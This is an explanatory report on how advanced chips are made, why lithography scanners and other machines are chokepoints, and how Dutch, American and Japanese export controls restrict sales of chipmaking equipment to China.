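# Dutch lithography controls, the US CHIPS Act and China's ability to make advanced chips

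## How advanced chips are made and who supplies the machines

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit, and the most advanced chips hold tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. Chipmakers produce them with machines that only a few companies can build, nearly all of them in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. The governments of these countries restrict sales of such machines to China. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML, the Dutch company that leads the industry, from selling China its most advanced machines, and in 2023 it extended the curbs to the best machines in the next tier, according to a December 2026 Hindustan Times article. The United States has broader rules. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, it also pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, on conditions that limit what they may do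 in China. In early December 2026 Congress was weighing whether to attach to the annual defence bill the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American restrictions.

Much of the argument over these measures is about whether a Chinese factory can manage without a given machine, who else might sell it one, and how long an imitation would take to develop. The answers differ from machine to machine because of how chips are made.

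### From wafer to chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that usually measures 300 mm across. Li (2023) describes the next steps in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer for ASML's website. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A coater then spreads a light-sensitive layer called photoresist over the film. The next step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines ultraviolet light through a plate that holds the blueprint of one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The usual kind of resist becomes soluble where the light strikes it, so a chemical developer washes those areas away and uncovers strips of the film beneath.

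An etching machine removes the film in those strips, using gases (dry etching) or liquid chemicals (wet etching). At some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts electricity, which creates the transistors. The fab then removes the leftover resist, a polishing machine flattens the surface where the next layer needs it, and the cycle starts again. After the last layer, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips for packaging.

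A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Engineers call this precision overlay. Counts of the manufacturing steps vary with what is treated as a step. ASML gives hundreds, Li gives thousands, and Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, gives more than 700 over three months.

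Because chipmaking takes so many steps, fabs check wafers throughout production to protect yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines measure line widths and overlay. Castellano, an industry analyst, puts the price of a 25-wafer cassette made on TSMC's 3 nm process at about $544,000, so one undetected fault can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. TSMC, of Taiwan, is the world's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

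### What a node is, and why AI chips need small features

The "3 nm" in that example is a node, the label for a generation of manufacturing. The number once referred to a length on the chip but no longer does. On TSMC's 5 nm process, the tightest metal wiring has a pitch (the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next) of 28 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography*. A lower node number still means a denser chip, but labels from different companies are only roughly comparable.

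Density matters because smaller transistors cut the energy, cost and time that each computation takes. ERT, a European industry association, places this principle at the root of the industry's long-term growth. AI processors benefit more than most chips because they perform the same simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. A designer who fits more transistors into the same area gets more computing from each chip, and a data centre that uses less energy per operation can run more chips on the same power supply. A country that cannot reach the newest nodes can still build AI processors, but it needs more silicon and electricity for the same amount of computing. AI processors also need fast memory beside them, usually high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of ordinary memory chips. The makers of those chips face the same pressure to shrink their components.

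### The limit that lithography sets

Deposition and etching add and remove material, but the pattern they follow comes from the scanner. Its resolution therefore sets the starting point for everything else. A formula that ASML and others call the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest detail that a scanner can print:

$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

The half-pitch is half the distance over which a pattern repeats, which is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the way the scanner illuminates the pattern. Engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

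The best machines that China can still buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser. In the most capable version, immersion DUV, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, higher than is possible in air. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 and multiplying by 0.25, the theoretical minimum for the process factor k1, gives a theoretical resolution limit of about 36 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* puts the practical limit at 40 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.28.

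Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the optics of the standard EUV scanner have an aperture of 0.33, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. In theory, the smallest detail the scanner can print is therefore about 10 nm (0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33). Its aperture is about a quarter of an immersion deep ultraviolet scanner's, but its wavelength is about a fourteenth, so it can print details roughly three and a half times finer. ASML's newest line, High-NA EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55. This lowers the theoretical limit to about 6 nm, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV* gives 8 nm as the resolution the machine can deliver.

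Solving the formula for k1 shows which machines can print a given layer in a single exposure. TSMC's 28 nm wiring pitch means a half-pitch of 14 nm. Printing that would require a k1 of 0.34 on an EUV scanner, which is comfortably achievable, and 0.10 on an immersion scanner, which is physically impossible.

### How multi-patterning gets past the limit

The formula limits a single exposure, but a fab can print one layer in several passes, which is called multi-patterning. In the simplest form, litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab prints and etches every other line, then shifts the pattern and does the same for the lines in between. This gets immersion lithography down to a pitch of 38 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, about half of what one exposure allows. Its weakness is overlay, the alignment between exposures. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to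 one side, every gap on that side shrinks by 3 nm.

Another method avoids the second exposure. The fab prints a set of lines once, deposits a film over them and etches it back so that the film remains only on the side walls of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one. These walls form a new pattern with half the original pitch. Repeating the process halves the pitch again, and the full sequence is called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The Belgian research centre imec describes it in *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* as one lithography step with additional deposition and etch steps. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred calculates that SAQP with an immersion scanner can reach a pitch of about 19 nm.

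Immersion DUV can reach a pitch of 19 nm, finer than the 28 nm pitch of a 5 nm chip's wiring. On pitch alone, it can therefore produce that wiring, as SemiAnalysis concludes. TSMC, Intel and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, have all made 7 nm products without EUV. Analysts found SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process when they took apart a phone, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*.

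Side walls form only parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. Cutting the lines takes further exposures, so a critical 7 nm metal layer needs three immersion exposures where EUV needs one. Over a whole 7 nm chip, ASML counted 34 lithography steps with immersion and 9 with EUV alone, though these figures date from before EUV was ready for mass production. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*, each extra pass needs its own mask and machine time, and adds another chance of a defect or overlay error.

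Small losses at each lithography step compound. As an illustration, if every step spoiled one chip in a hundred, 91% of the chips would be intact after nine steps and 71% after 34. Real fabs do not lose chips so evenly, but yield does tend to fall as steps are added. The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. A fab with a 40% yield has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as its competitor gets from one.

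Quadruple patterning also restricts how engineers can lay out a circuit, because it produces features in pairs of pairs. As chentfred reads them, SMIC's patent applications propose a compromise that uses quadruple patterning in dense zones, at a pitch of 24 nm, and litho-etch-litho-etch in other zones, where spacing is more flexible.

Economics limits multi-patterning more than optics does. SemiAnalysis treats quadruple patterning as the furthest that chipmakers can affordably take a generation of DUV. *Multi-patterning problems grow*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from before EUV entered production, reported the industry's fear that 5 nm chips would need octuple patterning, which engineers there regarded as a nightmare. That fear seems at odds with the 28 nm pitch that TSMC eventually chose for its 5 nm wiring, which quadruple patterning can reach. But the cuts and the vertical connections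 between layers need additional exposures, which a comparison of pitches leaves out.

Multi-patterning also shifts work from the scanner to the deposition and etching machines, so a Chinese fab without EUV needs more of these machines per wafer than a Taiwanese fab with it. Fabs with EUV still use immersion DUV machines. Most patterning steps on a 3 nm chip run on DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*, because only the finest layers justify the higher cost of EUV.

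### The companies that supply the machines

Chipmakers and their suppliers spent $135.1 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion in revenue, followed by Applied Materials (US), Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) and KLA (US). These companies mostly specialize in different machines. ASML makes scanners, Applied Materials is strongest in deposition and polishing, Lam in etching, and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron sells etching and deposition machines and nearly all coaters.

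The only other companies that matter in lithography are Nikon and Canon, both Japanese. Nikon makes immersion scanners but gave up on EUV in 2008. It sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the next three quarters, according to *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025). ASML shipped 131 immersion machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025. Nikon plans a new immersion model for its 2028 fiscal year and hopes to win customers on price, since ASML's advanced immersion machines average about $82.5 million each. Canon sells scanners with wavelengths longer than 193 nm, for less demanding layers.

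The table gives the most recent shares for each type of machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated the shares for lithography as a whole, deposition, dry etching and polishing by the suppliers' home country. The immersion figure is ASML's own claim, reported by van Gerven. The coater figure comes from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned. For inspection, Castellano's figure for KLA is well above the 60% in Smiley's *KLA Corporation (KLAC)* (2026), an investment analysis from the University of Iowa, probably because the two define the market differently.

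| Type of machine | Shares of the world market | Year |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML 100% | 2025 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML about 90%, Nikon the rest | early 2025 |
| All lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 |
| Coaters and developers | Tokyo Electron 91% | 2025 |
| Deposition, all kinds | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 |
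| Polishing | United States 60% | 2024 |
| Inspection and metrology | KLA 60% to 74%, Applied Materials under 10% | 2025 |

ASML relies on specialist suppliers and reportedly makes only 15% of an EUV machine in-house, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The German company Zeiss has supplied the optics for every ASML system since the late 1980s. EUV light does not pass through glass, so Zeiss makes mirrors for it, polished to a smoothness of less than the thickness of an atom. Trumpf, also German, builds the lasers that turn droplets of molten tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, developed that light source. It also makes the lasers inside DUV scanners, where its main competitor is Gigaphoton of Japan. Cymer's American origin matters legally because Washington claims authority over some foreign machines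 that contain American technology.

### China's chipmakers

Five Chinese companies feature often in the dispute. SMIC is a foundry, like TSMC, and makes the country's most advanced processors. Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, designs many of them, including its Ascend AI chips, and SMIC manufactures the current Ascend 950. Hua Hong is a smaller foundry that mostly makes older kinds of chip, such as those that manage power in cars and appliances. CXMT makes DRAM, which serves as the working memory of computers and is used to make high-bandwidth memory. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

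Fabs use immersion scanners to make both AI processors and the 28 nm chips that go into cars and consumer electronics. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. A government that wants to stop SMIC from making AI processors therefore has to decide how to treat scanners that also make chips for everyday products such as washing machines.

### What makes a machine a chokepoint

A machine is usefully called a chokepoint in export controls if it has no substitute, its few suppliers are all outside the target country, and it is slow to copy. Writers on export controls usually define the term by the first two conditions, and it is applied too loosely, to almost anything with a concentrated market. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives the example of wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers around a fab. Japan had 88% of that market in data from about 2021, but the machines are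 fairly simple and several other countries, including China, already make some. Withholding them would cause a nuisance for a year or two.

ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners. They are slow to copy because an imitator would have to reproduce the work of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer as well as ASML's own, and the original took decades of research across several countries. Immersion DUV is a working substitute at 7 nm and a costly one at 5 nm. Beyond that, costs rise quickly, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* entry treats EUV as a requirement for the absolute cutting edge. Denying China EUV has made advanced chips expensive to produce there, but not impossible.

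Immersion DUV comes closer to passing all three tests, at least for China. A fab without EUV has no other way to mass-produce chips near the cutting edge. The sellers are ASML and Nikon. As for copying, Beijing named lithography a strategic technology in a 2006 national science plan, long before the American controls, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* still describes it as the Achilles' heel of China's chip ambitions. CSET found that by 2024 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main scanner maker, had reached a 4% share only in i-line machines, which use 365 nm light to make older kinds of chip. CSET warns that sales are a lagging measure, and they would not reflect a prototype or a machine that a Chinese group had built for its own use. The larger weakness of immersion DUV as a chokepoint is that so many of the machines are already in China. According to the House Select Committee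 on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, China bought most of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024. A ban on new sales does not affect machines already there, so the question of substitutes becomes partly a question of whether China can get spare parts and repairs.

Every fab needs etching machines, and multi-patterning makes them even more important, but some of the suppliers are Chinese. Two Chinese companies, AMEC and NAURA, each had around 5% of the world market for dry etching machines in 2024, and China's total share had risen from about 2% to 11% in five years. Chinese firms have evidently been able to copy these machines fairly quickly. AMEC's machines have been used on TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, Lin notes, though not for the finest features, such as the transistors themselves. According to ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese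 etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but there are doubts about their speed and about how many of them Chinese firms could build at short notice.

A cut-off in etching machines would hurt for a while. Fabs usually take 6 to 18 months to qualify a new machine before using it in production, according to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*. Smiley similarly says that KLA's customers would have to requalify hundreds of process steps to change supplier. That delay would be much shorter than the two decades China has spent on lithography.

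Even "etching" and "deposition" are broad categories for judging the effect of export controls. China has 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition machines, a common type used to coat wafers, but under 1% for atomic layer deposition machines, which build up films one layer of atoms at a time and are needed for the most advanced transistors. Controls on physical vapour deposition machines would mostly shift sales to the Chinese toolmaker NAURA, but buyers would have almost no Chinese alternatives yet to atomic layer deposition machines.

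## The export rules now in force in the Netherlands and the United States

Dutch and American export controls both use lists of machines defined by measurements such as wavelength and overlay. The Netherlands requires a licence to export any listed machine, whoever the buyer is. The United States may also require a licence because of the buyer, the use or the citizenship of the engineers involved, and it claims authority over some machines that have never been in America.

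### The Dutch licence requirement

A 2021 EU regulation governs Dutch exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Anyone who sends an item on the regulation's common list, Annex I, out of the EU needs a licence from a member state. EUV scanners are on that list, so the Dutch government kept them out of China by withholding the licence, without needing a new law.

The common list did not cover immersion scanners, so the Dutch government used Article 9 of the regulation, which allows a member state to add goods of its own for reasons of public security or human rights. In March 2023 the foreign trade minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that other member states could copy the measure once the Netherlands had notified them. The minister doubted that many would do so at once, since few countries have such equipment.

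The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2023) took effect on 1 September 2023. Its central article bars anyone from exporting the listed equipment, software or technology from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The exporter applies to the head of Dutch customs and names the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter gave wrong information or broke a condition. The minister can also withdraw it if "national foreign and security policy" gives reason to, even when the customer has done nothing new.

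Under the 2023 list, a scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence only if it meets two criteria. The first is a resolution of 45 nm or finer, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25. An immersion scanner has a resolution of about 36 nm by this formula. A scanner that works in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so its resolution can be no finer than 48 nm and it falls outside the list. The second criterion is a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less, which measures how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one that the same scanner printed earlier. Overlay is a sensible criterion because multi-patterning depends on it. According to Flaherty's *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, the 2023 thresholds covered ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

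A year later, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024, no. 29008) extended the controls to scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, effective 7 September 2024. The legal text names no products, but the new range covers ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The minister justified the change by saying that these older machines can also help produce chips that make "a crucial contribution" to some advanced military uses.

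| Scanner | Overlay | ASML models | Source of the Dutch licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | any | all | EU common list |
| Newer immersion | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Dutch list from September 2023, EU common list since November 2025 |
| Older immersion | above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch list since September 2024 |
| Oldest immersion, and all scanners that work in air | above 2.40 nm, or resolution coarser than 45 nm | earlier models | none for the type of machine |

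Besides scanners, the 2023 version of the Dutch list covered three kinds of machine for depositing films, and pellicles, the thin covers that keep dust off an EUV mask. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) added much more from 1 April 2025, including inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and software that adjusts DUV mask patterns to print more accurately. It also added any equipment designed to raise the output of a listed scanner by at least 1%, so a fab can't get around the limit on new machines by speeding up its old ones.

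The latest change came in November 2025 and mostly moved entries from the Dutch control list to the EU's. The European Commission had added scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, along with some of the deposition machines, to the EU's common list, so the Dutch government deleted them from its own. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept a purely Dutch control on scanners with overlay from 1.50 to 2.40 nm and on their parts, software and technology. Customs converted existing licences without requiring new applications. Little changed for ASML, but a company shipping a scanner with overlay of 1.50 nm or less from Germany or France now needs a licence too. The control on the 1.50 to 2.40 nm band applies only in the Netherlands unless another member state adopts it.

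None of these texts singles out China. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) described the measure as country-neutral, and the licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU. ASML needs a licence to ship an NXT:2000i to TSMC in Taiwan just as it does to ship one to SMIC. Officials decide applications one by one, so the measure is "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In written answers to members of parliament, the minister said officials weigh the nature of the goods, the stated use and the end user (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America*, 2024).

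The minister also insisted in those answers that the Netherlands controls exports and does not restrict them, which is formally correct because the regulation contains no presumption of denial. But the government has used the same sort of licence requirement to refuse China every EUV scanner. The strictness of the Dutch rules therefore depends on licensing decisions that outsiders cannot see. The minister declined to say how many licences for parts in China were active or about to expire.

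The ministry expected only 24 licence applications at the start of the 2023 rule and 20 a year after that. For the 2024 extension, it expected nine more at the start and then five a year. ASML ships far more immersion scanners than that in a year, so the ministry probably expected some licences to cover several machines, which EU law allows.

### The four kinds of American control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of commercial goods. The controls on Chinese chipmaking began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), released on 7 October 2022, which covered AI chips, computers containing them, a first group of chipmaking machines, and supplies for supercomputers and advanced fabs. In October 2023, BIS issued two more rules. One added machines,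 and the other, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), revised the thresholds for chips and was meant to close loopholes in them. A third round, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, and BIS (2025) corrected it the following month.

Together these rules contain four kinds of control, and one sale can run into all of them.

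*Item controls* depend on what the product is. An exporter needs a licence to send the most advanced chipmaking machines to anyone in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. This countrywide control covers EUV scanners, immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and many etching, deposition and cleaning machines. The bureau usually refuses applications because it reviews them under a presumption of denial. In a December 2024 rule, it moved several machines into a milder category, including immersion scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. It reasoned that a countrywide requirement was not warranted for these machines because ordinary fabs also have legitimate uses for them. The same rule put a countrywide control on high-bandwidth memory, with a threshold so low that every stack then in production exceeded it.

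*End-use controls* depend on what the buyer will do with the product. A seller needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, even a wrench, if the seller knows that it will go to a building in China that produces "advanced-node" chips. For processors, the term means 16 or 14 nm and below, or any chip with three-dimensional transistors. For flash memory, it means 128 layers or more. For DRAM, it used to mean a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, but the bureau changed the definition because fabs could pack in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, for example by stacking. Since December 2024, a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

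The bureau applies the rule to each building separately, so a company could try to avoid controls on its ordinary line by putting its advanced line in the building next door. To limit this, the bureau requires sellers to treat both buildings as advanced if a bridge or tunnel connects them and one makes advanced chips, unless the bureau gives an opinion to the contrary.

Another end-use control protects foreign toolmakers' lead over Chinese ones by requiring a licence to supply listed American items to a Chinese-owned company for developing or making chipmaking machines. This would also have restricted American and allied toolmakers that have parts made in China, so the bureau issued a temporary general licence for the less sensitive parts. The December 2024 rule set that licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

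*Limits on people* apply even if no American product is involved. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China, including by servicing machines. When the rule appeared in October 2022, it also covered Americans working for foreign toolmakers. The October 2023 revision narrowed it, mainly by exempting individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the revision's aim as keeping American companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking while avoiding unintended effects.

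The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not send American items without a licence. SMIC has been on it since December 2020. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, counts 140 additions and 14 changed entries in December 2024, all connected with advanced chips. A listed company can set up a new one under another name, so the bureau also publishes warning signs. A seller must investigate before shipping if an unknown customer has senior engineers who came from a listed company, or asks for a machine built to a listed company's specification.

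In December 2024 the bureau created an exception that lets suppliers ship older equipment to listed fabs that do not make advanced chips. The supplier must give 45 days' notice of each shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm once a year that the fab is not using the machine for advanced chips. Only one company qualified when the exception began.

### How Washington claims authority over foreign machines

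The limits on people apply whatever the product is, but the other three kinds of control cover only items "subject to" the American regulations. Anything in the United States or made there qualifies, wherever it later goes. A scanner that ASML assembles in the Netherlands does not automatically qualify, but the bureau can bring it under the regulations in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, American jurisdiction depends on the value of a machine's controlled American parts as a share of its price. For sales to China, jurisdiction normally begins above 25%. For one of ASML's advanced immersion scanners, at the average price, that means American parts worth more than $20 million. For some machines the bureau has set the threshold at zero, so that a single American part is enough. It did this in October 2023 for scanners in the older band, overlay 1.50 to 2.40 nm, bound for a Chinese fab that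 makes advanced processors. The zero threshold does not apply if the country from which the scanner was first exported controls that kind of machine itself.

Japan already controlled exports of comparable lithography machines, but the Netherlands did not control the NXT:1980i until September 2024. For most of the year before that, ASML therefore needed an American licence to send one to an advanced Chinese fab. The Dutch extension tightened the rules for mature Chinese fabs. For advanced fabs, it mainly moved the licensing decision from the US government to the Dutch government.

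The foreign direct product rule looks at how somebody made the machine. Its December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment takes four steps:

1. Is the foreign machine of a listed type? The list matches the countrywide item control, so it includes scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less.
2. Does it have the right kind of American ancestry? It does if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, if a factory that relies on such technology made it, or if it contains a part from such a factory.
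3. Does the seller know that it is going to Macau or to a country under an American arms embargo?
4. Does an exemption apply?

Almost any chipmaking machine passes the second step, because these machines contain chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American tools are so common in the world's fabs that a seller should presume any chip was made with one. A Korean etching machine with a Taiwanese controller chip therefore counts, even if no American helped design it. The bureau adopted this version of the rule because Chinese companies kept buying foreign machines whose production depended on American technology.

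A second direct product rule applies to companies that the bureau links to advanced chip production and marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. It covers many more machines than the first rule, including the older band of scanners. A matching de minimis provision has no minimum, so a single American chip inside a machine brings it under the rules.

Most allied machines are exempted at the fourth step. A company needs no American licence under the countrywide version if it ships from one of 33 exempt countries and has no parent in China or another embargoed country. The exempt countries include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The bureau says it exempted these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and have the legal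 power to control the machines themselves.

Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement does not fully explain the exemption, since South Korea is a member too but is not exempt. Unlike South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan had both adopted their own control lists by December 2024, after long talks with Washington. Companies in the 33 exempt countries are free of the American licence requirement whether or not their national list matches the American one, so a Dutch or Japanese control could stay narrower than its American counterpart without the requirement applying. Companies elsewhere are exempt only for machines that their own government controls in an equivalent way.

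In December 2024, the Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer that every country ultimately decides its own export controls (*Vragen van het lid Dassen*, 2024). The minister added that ASML has sites in the United States and is therefore also bound by American rules.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

The US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, but it is not currently in force. The rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. At present, a subsidiary that is a separate legal company is covered only if the list names it. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that holdings are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies are enough. Control alone would not be enough, so a subsidiary would not be covered if a listed company appointed its board but held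 only 40%.

The rule applied for only a few weeks. After a trade agreement with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, the bureau extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The current trade truce, under which China has suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, ends on the same date, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule will return automatically. Chinese chipmakers often build fabs as joint ventures with local investors, so the rule could then cover fabs that are not currently named on any list.

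### Japan's list

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the Dutch ones. The economy ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list, including immersion scanners such as Nikon's and machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. The list is broader than the first Dutch one, as one would expect, since Japanese toolmakers cover more of the production process. Like the Dutch regulation, it applies to all destinations and does not mention China. However, exporters need an individual licence for a sale to China, while they can use simpler licences for about 40 friendly countries and regions.

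### Why Dutch and Japanese companies may repair what American companies may not

Suppliers install and calibrate chipmaking machines, then keep replacing worn parts and updating the software. An American toolmaker that wants to do this work in an advanced Chinese fab is subject to nearly every control at once. Its spare parts are American items going to a forbidden use. The controls on Americans who support advanced chip production cover both the company and its engineers, even if a part comes from Malaysia. If the fab is on the Entity List, the company needs a licence for that reason too.

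The rules also cover the licence keys that many machines need to run. These keys expire, and since December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security has applied the same export controls to a key as to the software or machine it unlocks. A fab that bought its machine legally but was later added to the Entity List cannot renew the key unless the supplier gets an export licence.

The Dutch regulation differs in that it controls what crosses the border and not the act of repair. Its list covers scanners, parts specially designed for them, and the software and technology necessary for their "use", a term that in EU law includes installation, maintenance and repair. An ASML engineer who flies to Shanghai to realign a lens with tools and knowledge already there is not exporting anything on the list. If the engineer needs a new lens element, ASML must apply for a licence, which the ministry may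 grant. The regulation does not forbid supplying an advanced fab. Since April 2025 the Dutch act on strategic services has also been a legal basis for the regulation, but the regulation's annex still lists only goods, software and technology.

The American direct product rules do not close the servicing gap, because they exempt Dutch and Japanese companies shipping from their home countries. An American company needs permission for servicing and has almost no chance of getting it, while a Dutch or Japanese competitor either needs none or applies to a government with no stated presumption of denial. The MATCH Act, still before Congress in early December 2026, is partly an attempt to close this gap.

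The gap is narrower than people sometimes suggest, because American export rules still apply to American parts when a foreign company handles them. ASML, for example, needs an American licence to send an advanced Chinese fab a replacement laser module from a Dutch warehouse if its subsidiary Cymer built the module in the United States. The 25% test does not exempt the module, because it is shipped on its own and not as part of a foreign product. A foreign supplier can look for another source or use stock already in China, but it cannot avoid the rules by relabelling an American part.

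### One older scanner, three cases

Take an NXT:1980i, a workhorse of Chinese fabs with overlay in the band between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. ASML ships it from the Netherlands.

If the buyer is a SMIC fab that makes 7 nm chips, ASML applies to Dutch customs for an export licence and names the fab as end user. The machine is in the band that only the Netherlands controls, so the decision rests on Dutch law alone. Officials weigh the scanner, its use and the buyer. The ministry said it added this band because of the risk from advanced chips with military uses, so officials could easily justify a refusal, though the regulation does not require one.

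ASML would need an American licence as well as a Dutch one only if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value. The zero threshold for American parts does not apply, because the Netherlands has controlled the machine itself since September 2024. The countrywide direct product rule covers only scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which excludes this one. If this part of SMIC has a Footnote 5 designation, a longer list that includes the scanner applies, but a Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands needs no licence under it.

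However, ASML needs an American licence if it sends the scanner to the same Footnote 5 fab from a warehouse in Singapore, which is outside the group of partner countries covered by the exemption. It also needs one to move a scanner already in China from another chipmaker to the SMIC fab, because American law treats that as a transfer to a new end user. Moving a scanner from a Chinese warehouse to the fab for which ASML originally exported it is not a transfer and needs no new licence.

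**If the buyer is a SMIC fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars**, the Dutch procedure is the same, because the licence requirement depends on the machine. Officials would weigh different facts, however, and an application for car chips is easier to approve. The American end-use control does not apply, provided that no bridge or tunnel connects the building to an advanced line. An American toolmaker would still need a licence to sell to SMIC because SMIC is on the Entity List.

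The difficulty is that SMIC might later move the scanner to a 7 nm line. Dutch officials can guard against this only through the licence conditions, and their main sanction is to withdraw the licence or refuse the next one. The United States had no claim over the scanner at the time of sale, but on paper SMIC would need an American licence if it transferred the scanner itself to a fab designated under Footnote 5. It is hard to see who would enforce that requirement inside China.

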